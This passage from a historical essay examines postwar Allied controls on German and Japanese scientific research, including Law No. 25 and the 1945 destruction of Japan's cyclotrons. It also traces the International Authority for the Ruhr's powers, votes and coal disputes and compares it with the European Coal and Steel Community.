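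- **Banned applied research:** anything wholly or primarily military, and every subject on a list called Schedule A. Allied Control Council officials put applied nuclear physics first on the list, followed by aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines and ship construction.
- **Applied research by permission:** subjects on a second list, Schedule B, which needed the zone commander's written consent in advance.
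- **Fundamental research:** allowed unless it was wholly or primarily military, or needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for military work.

Even permitted research could take place only in an establishment that the zone commander had authorised. Fundamental research meant exploratory work to discover new knowledge. Applied research, as the Allied Control Council defined it, began when someone tried to convert a result to industrial use, and it included pilot plants and prototype testing. A physicist could study the atomic nucleus, but not with a machine large enough to be of interest for weapons design.

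Each laboratory had to report to the zone commander every four months on all its activities, with enough data for a competent person to check the results. The Allied Control Council also required lists of staff and equipment, accounts on demand, and advance notice of any fundamental research on a Schedule A subject. Zone commanders could send inspectors. The director of a laboratory was personally responsible, and in serious cases a court could impose death or hard labour for life. CIA's *Research Establishments* catalogues the applications and four-monthly reports that laboratories in the American zone filed for 1946 to 1948.

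The law was milder than some people in Britain had wanted. *Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2019), a study of British policy, quotes a Conservative member of parliament who wanted to leave Germans only the higher humanities, such as architecture. The law came much closer to what the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane had proposed in April 1945: a ban on certain applied subjects, a licence for all research, and inspections without warning. Haldane thought that fundamental research posed little danger because discoveries take a long time to become weapons. That was generally reasonable, but nuclear fission had gone from discovery to bomb in under seven years.

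The four powers agreed on the law but enforced it separately, so a research institute's prospects depended on its zone. The Council decided to dissolve the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's leading research institutes. Oexle (1995), in *The British Roots of the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, shows that British officials opposed the decision and helped the society's scientists to found a successor in the British zone in September 1946. The American commander, General Lucius Clay, at first refused to admit the new society to his zone, but relented in 1947 after its president, the chemist Otto Hahn, visited him. By July 1949 all three western powers had recognised what is now the Max Planck Society. Nobody carried out the Council's decision, and the old society dissolved itself in 1960.

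British officials doubted from the beginning that restriction alone would work. In September 1945 the Deputy Chiefs of Staff warned that it would cause unrest among scientists without achieving its purpose. By the following summer, officials were also worried about Soviet recruitment, because Law No. 25 controlled laboratories but not rocket engineers who had no laboratory to work in. Hall found that one British board seriously considered imprisoning the most valuable experts permanently before dismissing the idea as impracticable. Instead, the British kept some of them and their families in a comfortable "transit hotel". Many of the men were deeply dissatisfied, which in some cases made them more willing to work for the Soviets.

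Reopening laboratories worked better. By 1948 Marshall Plan money was paying for German research, some of it military, and a survey of scientists at Göttingen found that most of their earlier discontent had gone. Hall attributes the change largely to fear of the Soviet Union, so better facilities were probably only part of the reason.

The controls loosened in stages. In January 1949 the western powers set up a Military Security Board to oversee disarmament, and a 1951 agreement on German industry kept its powers intact. The agreement, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1951), still required a licence for any ship with military features. Allied legislation on atomic energy also stayed in force. West Germany created a ministry for atomic affairs only in October 1955, five months after the occupation regime ended, and the country's first research reactor started up in 1957.

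### Japan's cyclotrons

In 1945 Japan had four cyclotrons, machines that accelerate charged particles so that physicists can fire them at atomic nuclei. Two were at Riken, a research institute in Tokyo, and the universities of Kyoto and Osaka had one each. In September MacArthur's headquarters banned the large-scale separation of uranium-235 and other radioactive materials. It also ordered laboratories to report their research since 1940 and to accept inspection at any time. Two American teams investigated and concluded that Japan had not come close to building a bomb. The physicist Karl Compton, who led one of them, advised the occupiers to permit basic nuclear research.

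In October Riken's leading physicist, Yoshio Nishina, asked to use a cyclotron for research in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. Headquarters agreed within two days. Two weeks later, according to Tanaka, a new order arrived from Washington to seize all atomic research facilities and stop all work on atomic energy and "related matters". MacArthur's staff asked whether this cancelled Nishina's permission. On 10 November the War Department told them to destroy the cyclotrons.

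*Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) describes an American naval officer's visit to Kyoto on 20 November to break the news. The physicist in charge, Bunsaku Arakatsu, protested that his cyclotron had no military use. Four days later, army engineers began dismantling the machines in all three cities at the same time. They dumped both Riken cyclotrons in Tokyo Bay.

The order to destroy the cyclotrons came from the office of General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project. Low writes that Groves had asked a member of his staff to "secure" them, and that someone apparently took this to mean destroying them. Scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the project's own laboratories, called the destruction "wanton and stupid", and New Zealand newspapers printed the phrase the next day in Press Association's *Wanton Act of Barbarism Alleged*. By mid-December the Secretary of War,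 Robert Patterson, had admitted a mistake. Australia had enquired about the reports, and in January the State Department sent it a note expressing regret. The note is printed with Acheson (1945), *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)*.

The ban stayed in force after the apology. An order of 15 December let scientists return to their laboratories but still prohibited atomic research, and Washington told MacArthur not to publish the order. Japanese physicists therefore knew only about the September rule against large-scale separation. Headquarters was supposed to enforce a much wider ban without revealing it, and Tanaka notes that it had to rely heavily on the scientists' own caution.

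To end this confusion, the United States proposed to the Far Eastern Commission in August 1946 that Japan be allowed basic nuclear research and teaching. It expected little trouble because Law No. 25 already allowed Germany the same, and Germany's bomb research had been far more advanced than Japan's. The revised American draft of December, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix "B" of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946), copied the German law's wording on fundamental research and large installations.

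The other members objected strongly. The Australian delegate, speaking for himself, saw no need for Japan to have any nuclear physics so soon, and New Zealand wanted to wait for the United Nations talks on atomic energy. The Soviet delegate suspected the Americans of wanting to lift restrictions in a chosen field. China's delegation recalled that the Japanese army had experimented on Chinese prisoners. In January 1947 the American delegation announced that it wanted a joint decision, whatever the outcome. On 30 January the Commission unanimously banned all atomic research in Japan, fundamental or applied.

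Here the Commission directed American policy, but only because the United States chose not to use its veto. Tanaka suggests that Washington wanted to share responsibility for the ban and to avoid an unnecessary quarrel just before Japan's new constitution took effect. The decision changed little, since it closely resembled the orders already in force. MacArthur's headquarters avoided issuing a new directive and again asked Washington to permit basic research, without success.

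The ban ended formally with the occupation on 28 April 1952, but it had weakened before then. Ernest Lawrence, the American physicist who invented the cyclotron, visited in 1951 and persuaded headquarters to let the Japanese build one. Riken's successor began building a small one that year around a prewar magnet.

### What the bans did

The clearest effect was on experimental physics in Japan. Riken's largest cyclotron, a 60-inch machine, had begun full experiments only in 1944, according to a history of the laboratory's accelerators by its physicists. Japan did not have another of that size until a 63-inch cyclotron began operating in Tokyo in October 1957, twelve years after the destruction.

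The prohibition can't account for all twelve. Japan was poor, which was partly why the occupation's economic staff were reluctant to approve even a small cyclotron in 1951. Scientists could not send mail abroad until May 1948 or import western science books until 1949. Low also reports that Nishina's was the only research programme the occupiers stopped. Other scientists avoided anything that might look forbidden, and research avoided in this way leaves few records. Physicists turned to theory, where they did very well, but Hideki Yukawa and Sin-itirō Tomonaga had begun their Nobel Prize-winning work before the occupation.

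The causes are even harder to separate in Germany. Hall judges that Law No. 25 seriously limited research and threatened economic recovery. But Physics Today's *German science* points out that many of the country's best scientists had died or emigrated under the Nazis, and that bombing had damaged the laboratories. The Allies also took equipment, patents and people as reparations. In October 1946 the Soviet authorities moved more than 2,000 German specialists to the Soviet Union in a single operation.

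The evidence that the bans prevented weapons development is weak. Neither country is known to have run a secret nuclear weapons programme under occupation, but with foreign troops throughout both countries and their industry in ruins, neither had much chance to, whether or not research was banned. The bans had one clear gap, which the Versailles inspectors would have recognised. German experts could still contribute to a foreign weapons programme after leaving Germany.

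### How authority came back

The western powers returned authority to Germans piecemeal. In April 1949 their foreign ministers agreed on an Occupation Statute for the new West German state and sent it to the Germans drafting its constitution. The US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Truman* (1949) includes the full text. Germans would have full legislative, executive and judicial powers except those the occupiers reserved for themselves, which included disarmament "and related fields of scientific research", the Ruhr, foreign affairs, foreign trade and the security of Allied forces.

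The exceptions to self-government went beyond the list. Ordinary laws took effect after 21 days if the occupiers did not object, but changes to the constitution needed their express approval. The occupiers could also take back full authority if they thought it essential for security, for democratic government or for their international obligations. They only had to notify the German authorities first and give reasons. The three governments recorded in a secret memorandum that they retained the supreme authority they had assumed in June 1945. West Germany in 1949 was largely self-governing but not sovereign by the definition used here.

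The Statute provided for a review within 18 months, and in March 1951 the occupiers let West Germany set up a foreign ministry. Agreements that came into force on 5 May 1955 ended the occupation regime and brought West Germany into the western alliance. The three powers kept their rights over Berlin, reunification and a final peace settlement. The Soviet Union recognised East Germany as sovereign the same year, but kept similar rights and a large army there.

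Japan formally recovered its authority all at once. The peace treaty signed at San Francisco in September 1951 set no limits on Japanese armaments, unlike the treaties with Germany's other wartime allies. On the same day, however, Japan signed a security treaty that let American forces stay. Japan could not end that treaty or grant bases to any other country without American consent. When the occupation ended in April 1952, some 200,000 American troops remained, and the United States went on governing Okinawa until 1972. The Japanese government consented to the security treaty, but refusing would probably have prolonged the occupation, so the treaty falls somewhere between a contract and coercion.

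The four Allied powers gave up their remaining rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole in a treaty they signed with the two German states in Moscow on 12 September 1990. The treaty gave united Germany full sovereignty over its internal and external affairs. The four powers suspended their rights at reunification on 3 October, and the treaty came into force in March 1991. In return, Germany confirmed its borders, renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and capped its forces at 370,000. German ministers negotiated that cap, unlike the limit the victors imposed on Germany's army in 1919.

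### Why the occupiers gave power back

Hall puts Britain's cost of supporting its zone of Germany at about £140 million in the first two years, when Britain itself was nearly bankrupt. The Allies made this worse with their March 1946 plan to cut German industry to about half its 1938 level, because Germany needed exports to pay for food. They raised the limits on industry in August 1947. Secretary of State Acheson told Truman in 1949 that the new arrangements would reduce the burden of the occupation. Cost explains why the occupiers wanted fewer officials and more German industry, but it explains less well why they gave up legal powers that cost almost nothing to keep, such as the right to veto German laws.

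Rivalry with the Soviet Union better explains those, and the timing. Acheson thought that the three powers would probably not have agreed on Germany in April 1949 without the North Atlantic Treaty, signed four days earlier. He didn't say why, but a promise of American help presumably made France less afraid of a German revival. The Korean War then convinced western governments that they needed German soldiers, and West German rearmament became part of the 1955 settlement. The war also made American bases in Japan more valuable.

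But the Cold War also prolonged Allied authority. The western powers' right to keep troops in Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone, rested on the defeat of Germany and the supreme authority they had assumed in 1945. Giving up what remained of that authority would have undermined their position in the city, so they kept it for 35 years after the occupation regime ended and gave it up only when the Soviet Union was ready to do the same.

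Local consent alone had little effect. Germans protested against the dismantling of their factories, sometimes with go-slows and sabotage, but it went on for years. Consent began to matter once the occupiers wanted things they could not easily get by giving orders, such as willing soldiers, secure bases and scientists who would not leave for the Soviet Union. Konrad Adenauer in West Germany and Shigeru Yoshida in Japan led elected governments that wanted to side with the West, and both could ask for the end of the occupation in return. If either country had elected a government that favoured neutrality, the western powers would have had to choose between using their reserved powers, which the Occupation Statute had preserved in West Germany, and keeping their promise of self-government.

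## The International Authority for the Ruhr

In the 1949 Occupation Statute, the western powers reserved authority over the Ruhr, among other subjects. The region was the centre of German heavy industry, and steelmakers in France, Belgium and Luxembourg depended on its coke. On 28 April 1949 those three countries, Britain, the United States and the Netherlands founded the International Authority for the Ruhr to decide how much of the region's coal, coke and steel Germany could use and how much it had to export. West Germany joined that December, with three of the fifteen votes. This makes the Authority harder to classify than arms inspection or military government, in which Germany had no vote.

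### What France wanted and what it got

France had asked for much more than the Authority. After the war it wanted to separate the Ruhr from Germany and place it under an international regime, but Britain, which occupied the region, refused. The French foreign ministry also wanted international ownership of the mines and steelworks. From February 1947 it proposed an organisation that would manage the Ruhr's industries and distribute their output, according to CVCE. The ministry wanted to keep the Ruhr from arming Germany again and to stop the great industrial trusts from re-forming.

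Britain and the United States kept acting without France. In November 1947 they put the mines under a German administration, and a year later they issued a law on breaking up the coal and steel companies. France protested both times. But in March 1948 the Americans agreed to an international authority, on condition that it helped the Marshall Plan, their aid programme for European recovery, which relied on supplies from the Ruhr. The Soviet Union and its allies, which had no part in the plan, condemned the authority that June.

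The six governments settled the details in London at the end of 1948. Jackson (1949), in *Memorandum by Mr. Wayne G. Jackson*, reported on the talks for the State Department. He wrote that the French wanted several layers of protection against German rearmament: a ban on making certain products, a permanent ceiling on steel to leave none to spare for weapons, and supervision of investment so that they could object early to a new plant. Jackson also saw a commercial motive, since France and the Benelux countries were expanding their own steel industries and feared a competitor with lower costs. But he doubted that this explained much of the public support for holding the Ruhr back, and pointed out that if the steel industry moved west, military potential would move with it.

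France got neither international ownership nor control of management. The founders gave the main security tasks to the Military Security Board and put off deciding who would inherit the occupiers' powers over the companies. Pig iron, the raw material for steel, was one of the most contested issues. If the Authority could order its export, it could limit how much steel Germany made. The founders allowed such orders only as an exception and required twelve of the fifteen votes to approve them. France and the Benelux countries together had six votes, so they would need the support of at least two of the other three members.

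### The Authority's powers

The London agreement, which CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949) reproduces in full, gave the Authority three main powers:

- **Division of output (Article 14).** The Authority set the minimum amounts of coal, coke and steel that the Ruhr had to make available for export. It had to ensure "adequate access" for the cooperating countries while taking Germany's "essential needs" into account, but the agreement defined neither phrase. The Authority did not decide which countries received the exports.
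- **Discriminatory practices (Article 15).** It could examine German freight rates, prices, quotas and tariffs that affected these products. If it found that a practice was artificial or discriminatory and impeded foreign access or distorted trade, it could order the Germans to change or end it.
- **Investigation (Article 20).** It could demand reports and forecasts, question witnesses, and examine records and installations in the Ruhr. Investigations elsewhere in Germany required a special procedure.

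Article 26 prohibited the Authority from using its powers to protect any country's commercial interests or to prevent peaceful technological development. This was an important formal limit because France and the Benelux countries feared German competition, but the founders provided no court to enforce it.

The Authority could not enforce its decisions itself. While the occupiers held supreme authority in Germany, it passed its decisions to them and they made sure Germans complied. The occupiers could modify an export quota that conflicted with their own agreements on financial aid or on the allocation of coal and steel. Once their supreme authority ended, the German government would have to carry out the decisions. Jackson reported that the European governments doubted whether the Americans would let the Authority function in any real sense during the occupation, since the United States insisted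 on a dominant say in Germany's foreign trade.

### Fifteen votes

France, Germany, Britain and the United States had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Eight votes were enough for most decisions, including export quotas and orders to end discriminatory practices. Twelve were needed to adopt or change the rules of procedure, choose the executive secretary, organise the staff or allocate pig iron.

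At first the occupiers cast Germany's three votes themselves. *Charter of the International Authority for the Ruhr*, a draft from the autumn of 1948 by Clay, the American commander, described these votes as "trusteed" with the occupying powers. The final agreement dropped the word but still had a joint representative of the occupiers who ran the Ruhr's economy cast the votes as a block until those occupiers decided that a German government had accepted its obligations.

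| States voting together | Votes | Eight-vote decisions | Twelve-vote decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, casting Germany's votes | 9 | Could pass | Could not pass |
| Britain, the United States and France, casting Germany's votes | 12 | Could pass | Could pass |
| Britain, the United States and France, without Germany's votes | 9 | Could pass | Could not pass |
| France, Benelux and Germany | 9 | Could pass | Could not pass |
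| France and Benelux | 6 | Could not pass | Could not pass |
| Germany alone | 3 | Could not pass | Could not pass |

When the six governments signed the agreement, Britain and the United States ran the Ruhr's economy together. With Germany's votes as well as their own, they had nine, enough on paper to set export quotas over the objections of France, which had most wanted the Authority. If France joined them in running the economy and casting the German votes, the three would have twelve, enough to make every decision without the Benelux countries. Britain and the United States disagreed about how to cast the German votes. The Americans wanted the controlling voice whenever a decision affected Germany's foreign trade, as they had in the joint trade agency for the two zones, and the British refused.

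Even after West Germany began casting its own votes, it could not block any decision alone. The other six members had twelve votes, enough even for decisions with the higher threshold. West Germany needed only one ally, even Luxembourg, to block one of those decisions, but it needed members with five more votes to block an ordinary one.

West Germany could benefit from its three votes only when the founders disagreed. If France and the Benelux countries had opposed Britain and the United States, each side would have had six votes, and West Germany's three would have settled the matter. Ophüls (1951), an official in the West German justice ministry, therefore slightly overstated the case in *Von der Ruhrbehörde zum Schumanplan* by concluding that Germany's votes had no decisive influence anywhere.

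### Decisions that excluded Germany

West Germany could not cast its three votes on some of the most important matters. It had all the duties of a member of the Authority, but the agreement distinguished members from "Signatory Governments", the six founders.

Under Article 24, the founders alone would decide whether the German government had failed to carry out the Authority's decisions. Their representatives would give the German government written notice and a chance to explain itself. They could then declare it in default and recommend measures against it, by a majority of their own twelve votes. The recommendations would go to the occupation authorities while the occupiers held supreme authority, and to the six governments afterwards. If the representatives thought something the German government was doing might frustrate the Authority's work, they could order it to stop at once. The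 German government would then have fifteen days to ask for a hearing before the same representatives.

Under Article 27, if any two members complained that the Authority's policies were inconsistent with the agreement, all the members had to consult. If the policy concerned disarmament, demilitarisation or denazification, two members other than Germany had to support the complaint. West Germany therefore needed the support of one other member for an ordinary complaint and two for a complaint on these subjects, where the founders were least likely to take its side.

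Article 33 let the founders amend the agreement by unanimous consent, on the Authority's recommendation. The three occupying powers could terminate the agreement after consulting the Benelux governments. West Germany had no part in either decision. The founders took turns chairing the Council. Members paid the Authority's expenses in proportion to their votes on the Council, so Germany's share was a fifth.

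### How West Germany joined

The Authority began work in Düsseldorf in September 1949, the month in which the first West German government took office. At first the new state could send only an observer, and a British officer represented Germany on the Council. CVCE's *Kabinettssitzung der Bundesregierung* (1949) records that, at a cabinet meeting on 25 October, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer recommended appointing a German delegate. He had previously made recognising the Authority conditional on its extension to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg industrial regions, but he made the recommendation although this condition had not been met.

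On 22 November Adenauer and the three Allied high commissioners signed a wider bargain at the Hotel Petersberg, near Bonn. German History in Documents and Images' *The Petersberg Agreement* (1949) gives the terms. West Germany declared that it would apply to join the Ruhr Authority and promised to cooperate with the Military Security Board. The occupiers took eighteen named synthetic oil, rubber and steel plants off the dismantling list, apart from some specialised equipment, and ended dismantling in Berlin. They also relaxed the limits on shipbuilding and let West Germany begin to re-establish consular relations. Steel production remained capped at 11.1 million tons a year.

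The next day an Allied spokesman said that Adenauer had definitely committed West Germany to the obligations of the Ruhr agreement, according to Papers Past's *Control of the Ruhr*, a press report from Bonn. As Ophüls describes the dispute, the opposition objected to such a commitment, arguing that a declaration of membership would be an international agreement that would bind West Germany and obstruct a genuinely European solution. The government replied that it was making no new agreement, because the Authority's rules already applied to Germany under occupation law and by joining it would only use a right that those rules gave it.

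The main opposition came from the Social Democrats, but CVCE reports that the Free Democrats, members of Adenauer's coalition, were also particularly irritated. The trade unions sided with the government. *The Ruhr Authority* (Hufschmid, 1950), an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that the union leader Hans Böckler considered the agreement a defamation of Germany and its workers but recommended joining for the sake of Europe's future. The unions got to nominate the deputy German representative, Heinz Potthoff.

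Adenauer applied on 1 December. In *United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy) to the Secretary of State*, McCloy (1949), the American high commissioner, proposed to admit West Germany under Article 9(c) instead of Article 31, the accession clause. The occupying powers would then judge without the Benelux governments whether West Germany's acceptance was adequate. He seems not to have succeeded, because West Germany acceded under Article 31 with effect from 16 December, according to *Overeenkomst inzake de instelling van een Internationaal Orgaan voor het Ruhrgebied* (Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, 1951), in the Dutch government's treaty series. The Dutch entry treats this as ordinary accession to a treaty, which was the opposition's reading. Ophüls maintains, however, that in later negotiations the Allies never argued that West Germany had bound itself by treaty.

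### Coal quotas, prices and freight rates

The Authority's secretary-general was Georges Kaeckenbeeck, a Belgian jurist who had presided for fifteen years over an arbitration court in the industrial region of Upper Silesia. He told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the Authority could and must be the first step towards international control of all western Europe's industrial regions. In practice, it mostly set quotas for coal exports. It did not allocate steel for export, because foreign buyers had no trouble getting it, and it used its powers against discrimination sparingly.

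Coal was fairly plentiful in the Authority's first year, and the Council set its first four quarterly export quotas unanimously. Potthoff's *Ruhrbehörde im Zwielicht* (1950) describes three disputes from that period.

One dispute was about coal prices. The West German government held prices at home down because they affected the cost of living, while foreign demand had pushed export prices up, so foreign buyers paid on average 5.46 marks a ton more than Germans. Most of the Council wanted to remove the difference by January 1951, which would have cost West Germany about 100 million marks a year. The German delegation resisted, mainly with British support, and the Council settled for reducing the gap by 1.09 marks from July 1950. The other five members could have outvoted Britain and West Germany, which had only six votes between them, and Potthoff credits the majority with choosing to compromise.

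France also complained that German freight rates were discriminatory. The railways charged 4.66 pfennigs per ton-kilometre to carry coal and coke to French and Luxembourg steelworks, but only 2.3 to German seaports and 2.17 to the steel district of Salzgitter. The German delegation answered that governments everywhere, including the French, used low freight rates to help poorly located industries, and asked the other members to disclose their own rates. Article 15 did not oblige them to, because it covered only German practices. The dispute was still unresolved when Potthoff wrote in September 1950.

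The third dispute concerned data. West Germany, like other recipients of Marshall Plan aid, had to submit detailed economic programmes each year. When that requirement lapsed for everyone, some members of the Authority wanted West Germany to keep supplying the same material. The German delegation refused, calling the demand discriminatory. After several tense meetings, the Council accepted much less detailed figures, although Article 20 entitled it to whatever reports it considered necessary. The Allies lost little by this concession, because they could get the same figures from their own coal and steel control groups.

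Potthoff sat on the Council and Ophüls worked for the government that chose to join, so both had reason to show that membership had been worthwhile. But their evidence is quite specific, and neither defends the agreement itself.

The Authority abandoned this restraint when coal ran short. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, increased demand for coal across Europe. West Germany wanted to keep more of its coal, while its neighbours wanted it to export more. In January 1951 France refused to consider raising the limit on German steel production until the Allies had found an acceptable way to allocate German coal. In each of the first three quarters of 1951 the other members outvoted the German representative on the export quota. Ophüls thought the Authority had felt compelled by the general shortage to use Article 14 more widely, and wrote that this had caused a lot of ill feeling.

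By the autumn of 1951 the quarrels threatened to turn national parliaments against the Schuman Plan, that year's coal and steel treaty. The Allies therefore moved the coal negotiations to Bonn, where the High Commission's economic advisers worked out a formula that tied exports to production. They also let West Germany charge more for exported coal. This ended the Authority's work on coal, the only product for which it had set quotas.

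### The four tests

By the four tests set out earlier, the Authority was an imposed control in the form of an international organisation.

West Germany could not have refused the Authority. The six governments had agreed in March 1948 that international control of the Ruhr must exist before any provisional German government did. The American ambassador in London explained that "even one day" before would be enough, in a telegram quoted in the notes to the U.S. Department of State's *Report of the Working Party on the Ruhr*. Adenauer's government could refuse only its seat, and if it did, the occupiers would have gone on casting Germany's votes. The government relied on this when it told its critics that the rules bound Germany whether or not it took the seat.

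West Germany's seat on the Authority looks more like the result of a bargain. The occupiers wanted West Germany to take it, and Adenauer got valuable concessions in the Petersberg Agreement. But the largest concession was that the victors would stop dismantling German factories, which they were doing only because they had won the war. As with Krasner's cases, whether the agreement was a contract or coercion depends on the baseline. It left West Germany better off than it had been in November 1949, but it did not mean that Germans had delegated control of the Ruhr to the Authority.

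Ophüls objected that the rule for sharing out coal in a crisis applied to only one country. He had no objection in principle to sharing, since a country that wants to sell freely in normal times can't reasonably keep all its coal during a shortage. But while the Ruhr had to supply its neighbours in a shortage, they had no obligation to buy its coal or cut their own production when coal was abundant. The Ruhr's output would therefore absorb the fluctuations of the whole market.

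The American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, had raised much the same problem in March 1948, when the six governments were drafting the rule against German trade discrimination. He warned that the United States would find it very hard to see the rule enforced if other countries did not treat German trade the same way. He said a one-sided rule would put German business at a disadvantage without making anyone safer, and would add to what the United States was paying for German imports. The preamble to the final agreement mentioned lower trade barriers for all, but only the German side had enforceable obligations.

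The voting rules gave West Germany as many votes as France. West Germany had real influence when the founders disagreed or did not much care about the outcome. Its influence was weakest in 1951, when both sides badly needed the coal. Only the founders could declare a default or amend the agreement, so they could have overruled the Council's German member on almost anything that mattered enough to them.

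West Germany also had no right to leave. Under Article 32, the agreement was to remain in force until a peace settlement with Germany, which did not come until 1990. Only the occupying powers, or later all six founders, could end it before then.

They did so quickly because several of them had lost interest in keeping the Authority. Its work overlapped with that of the Allied High Commission. Britain preferred to take important questions to the organisation that coordinated Marshall Plan aid, where decisions had to be unanimous, so it could not be outvoted. France was dissatisfied with a body dominated by the British and Americans, but would not give up international control of the Ruhr without a replacement, which the Schuman Plan provided. In a May 1951 cabinet paper, the British Foreign Office (1951) recommended agreeing to abolish the Authority as soon as practicable after the new treaty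 took effect.

The six founders signed a protocol to that effect in Paris on 19 October 1951. West Germany, which had been demanding the Authority's abolition, did not sign. Accounts of when the Authority ended differ because the founders closed it down in stages. They signed a further agreement on 27 May 1952, which CVCE treats as the official end of the Authority's activities. That agreement came into force in June. The Authority held its last meeting on 11 February 1953, the day after the common market for coal opened.

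## How control of Germany became shared European control

On 9 May 1950, eight months after the Ruhr Authority began work, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed a different arrangement in which France and West Germany would place all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, and other European countries could join them. The High Authority's decisions would "bind France, Germany and other member countries", according to the European Union's *Schuman declaration* (1950). Jean Monnet, the head of France's planning commission, had drafted the plan with a few colleagues.

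In 1919 and again in the Ruhr, the victors had exempted themselves from the controls they placed on Germany. Schuman offered to put French industry under the kind of control France had wanted for the Ruhr. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg accepted, and the six countries signed a treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. Britain, which had fought on the winning side and occupied the Ruhr, did not join.

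### The High Authority

The *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community* set up a common market in which members could no longer put tariffs or quotas on each other's coal and steel, or subsidise their own producers. Companies kept their owners, but the High Authority could:

- tax production at up to one percent of its value, or more if two-thirds of the governments agreed;
- set maximum prices, and minimum prices in a crisis;
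- demand companies' investment plans, and cut off outside finance for any plan that depended on subsidies;
- approve or forbid mergers;
- fine companies that fixed prices, shared out markets or gave false information.

The High Authority had nine members, no more than two from any one country. The governments chose eight by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. Members served six-year terms and could not take instructions from any government. They could have no business interests in coal or steel during their term or for three years afterwards. The Authority decided by majority vote. Its "decisions" were binding in every detail, while its "recommendations" were binding only in their aim and let the recipient choose the means.

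The High Authority needed the agreement of a Council, made up of one minister from each government, for the most intrusive measures. Agreement normally required four of the six votes, including at least one from a country that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only West Germany and France produced that much, so neither could block a measure alone, but the two together could. If the Council split three to three and the High Authority insisted on its proposal, it passed if West Germany and France were both in favour.

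A court of seven judges could annul the High Authority's decisions if the Authority had exceeded its powers, broken procedural rules, violated the treaty or abused its position. Both governments and companies could appeal. The judges could not normally question the Authority's reading of the economic facts. An assembly of 78 delegates from the six countries could force all nine members of the High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote against their annual report.

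### Compared with the Ruhr Authority

| Subject | Ruhr Authority | Coal and Steel Community |
|---|---|---|
| Industry covered | The Ruhr | Coal and steel in all six countries (Article 79) |
| Who decided | Government delegates with weighted votes | Nine independent members, with the Council's agreement on some matters (Articles 9, 13 and 28) |
| Shortage | Germany had to export a minimum amount | All members shared supplies (Article 59) |
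| Glut | No duty on the neighbours to buy or cut back | Production quotas for all (Article 58) |
| Discrimination | Only German practices | Practices in every member state (Articles 4, 60 and 70) |
| Inspection | The Ruhr, and elsewhere in Germany by a special procedure | All six countries, with the powers of local tax inspectors (Article 86) |
| Breach by a state | The founders judged Germany | The High Authority judged any member, which could appeal to the court (Article 88) |
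| Amendment | The founders alone | Every member had to ratify (Article 96) |
| Duration | Until a peace settlement, unless the occupiers or founders ended it sooner | Fifty years, with no withdrawal clause (Article 97) |

The treaty dealt with several quarrels that had divided the Ruhr Authority, including one over freight rates. Under Article 70, railways had to charge the same rate for the same goods over the same route, whichever member country the goods were going to. Each country also had to publish its rates or report them to the High Authority. France and West Germany both got what they had asked for by accepting the same duty.

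The new treaty also removed the one-sided duty to share coal that Ophüls had criticised. The Council would now allocate scarce supplies by unanimous vote. If it could not agree, the High Authority would divide them among the countries according to consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal came from. In a slump, the High Authority could, with the Council's agreement, limit everyone's production, tax companies that exceeded a set level and use the money to support those that had cut back the most. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked for these crisis powers and the Council refused.

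France gave up its place among the founders who could judge Germany and its freedom to protect its own steelmakers, but it kept some of what it had won in the war. The Saar, a German coal region that France had attached to its own economy, counted as French in the allocation of assembly seats. France also remained one of West Germany's occupiers until 1955, with a share in the Military Security Board.

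### Why France agreed

By May 1950 France was losing the argument with Britain and the United States over the Ruhr. In a memorandum of 3 May, Monnet predicted that when West Germany asked to make more steel, France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would give way. This explains the timing of the Schuman Plan well.

It is harder to explain why France was willing to bind itself when it could have asked for guaranteed coal deliveries instead. Part of the reason is that Adenauer wanted equality. According to CVCE, he thought the Ruhr Authority was justified only as a start towards a European federation. France also did not expect to keep its existing control, although that control still worked. In 1951 the Ruhr Authority was outvoting West Germany on coal exports in the same months that the six governments signed the treaty to replace it.

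The economic historian Alan Milward gives more weight to commercial interest. In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984), he treats the Schuman Plan as a way to save France's modernisation programme, which depended on coke from the Ruhr. West Germany also stood to gain, because it would escape one-sided controls and have a better chance of raising its steel output. The rules on equal access and shared shortages fit this account. But French steelmakers fought the plan, so the gains were far from obvious to them. A government can reasonably judge the national interest differently from its steelmakers, though, and Monnet wanted to expose them to competition.

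John Gillingham's *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945–1955* (1991) emphasises American power. In October 1949 Secretary of State Acheson urged Schuman to take the lead in bringing West Germany into western Europe. Early in 1951 the treaty talks stalled because Ruhr industrialists did not want to break up their steel groups and their joint coal-sales agency. McCloy worked out terms for the break-up, and Adenauer accepted them in March, a month before the signing. This is good evidence that American pressure helped decide the terms on which West Germany joined, but weaker evidence about France's decision, because Monnet's group wrote the plan on its own and Acheson heard of it only days before the announcement. The Americans also didn't get everything quickly, as the coal-sales agency survived until the spring of 1953.

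Federalist ideas probably influenced the design of the Coal and Steel Community more than France's decision to propose it. In his declaration, Schuman called the High Authority the first concrete foundation of a European federation. If France had only wanted coal, it would have had little reason to propose an executive independent of governments instead of the usual committee of ministers. The Netherlands and Belgium were less enthusiastic about this independence, and the negotiators added the Council largely at their insistence.

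### Did West Germany join freely?

West Germany's parliament debated the treaty before approving it in January 1952. It could have refused, as the Social Democrats wanted, but that would have left the old controls in place. According to Tractatenblad (1953), the founders of the Ruhr Authority had agreed to sign the agreement ending it only once the new treaty was in force.

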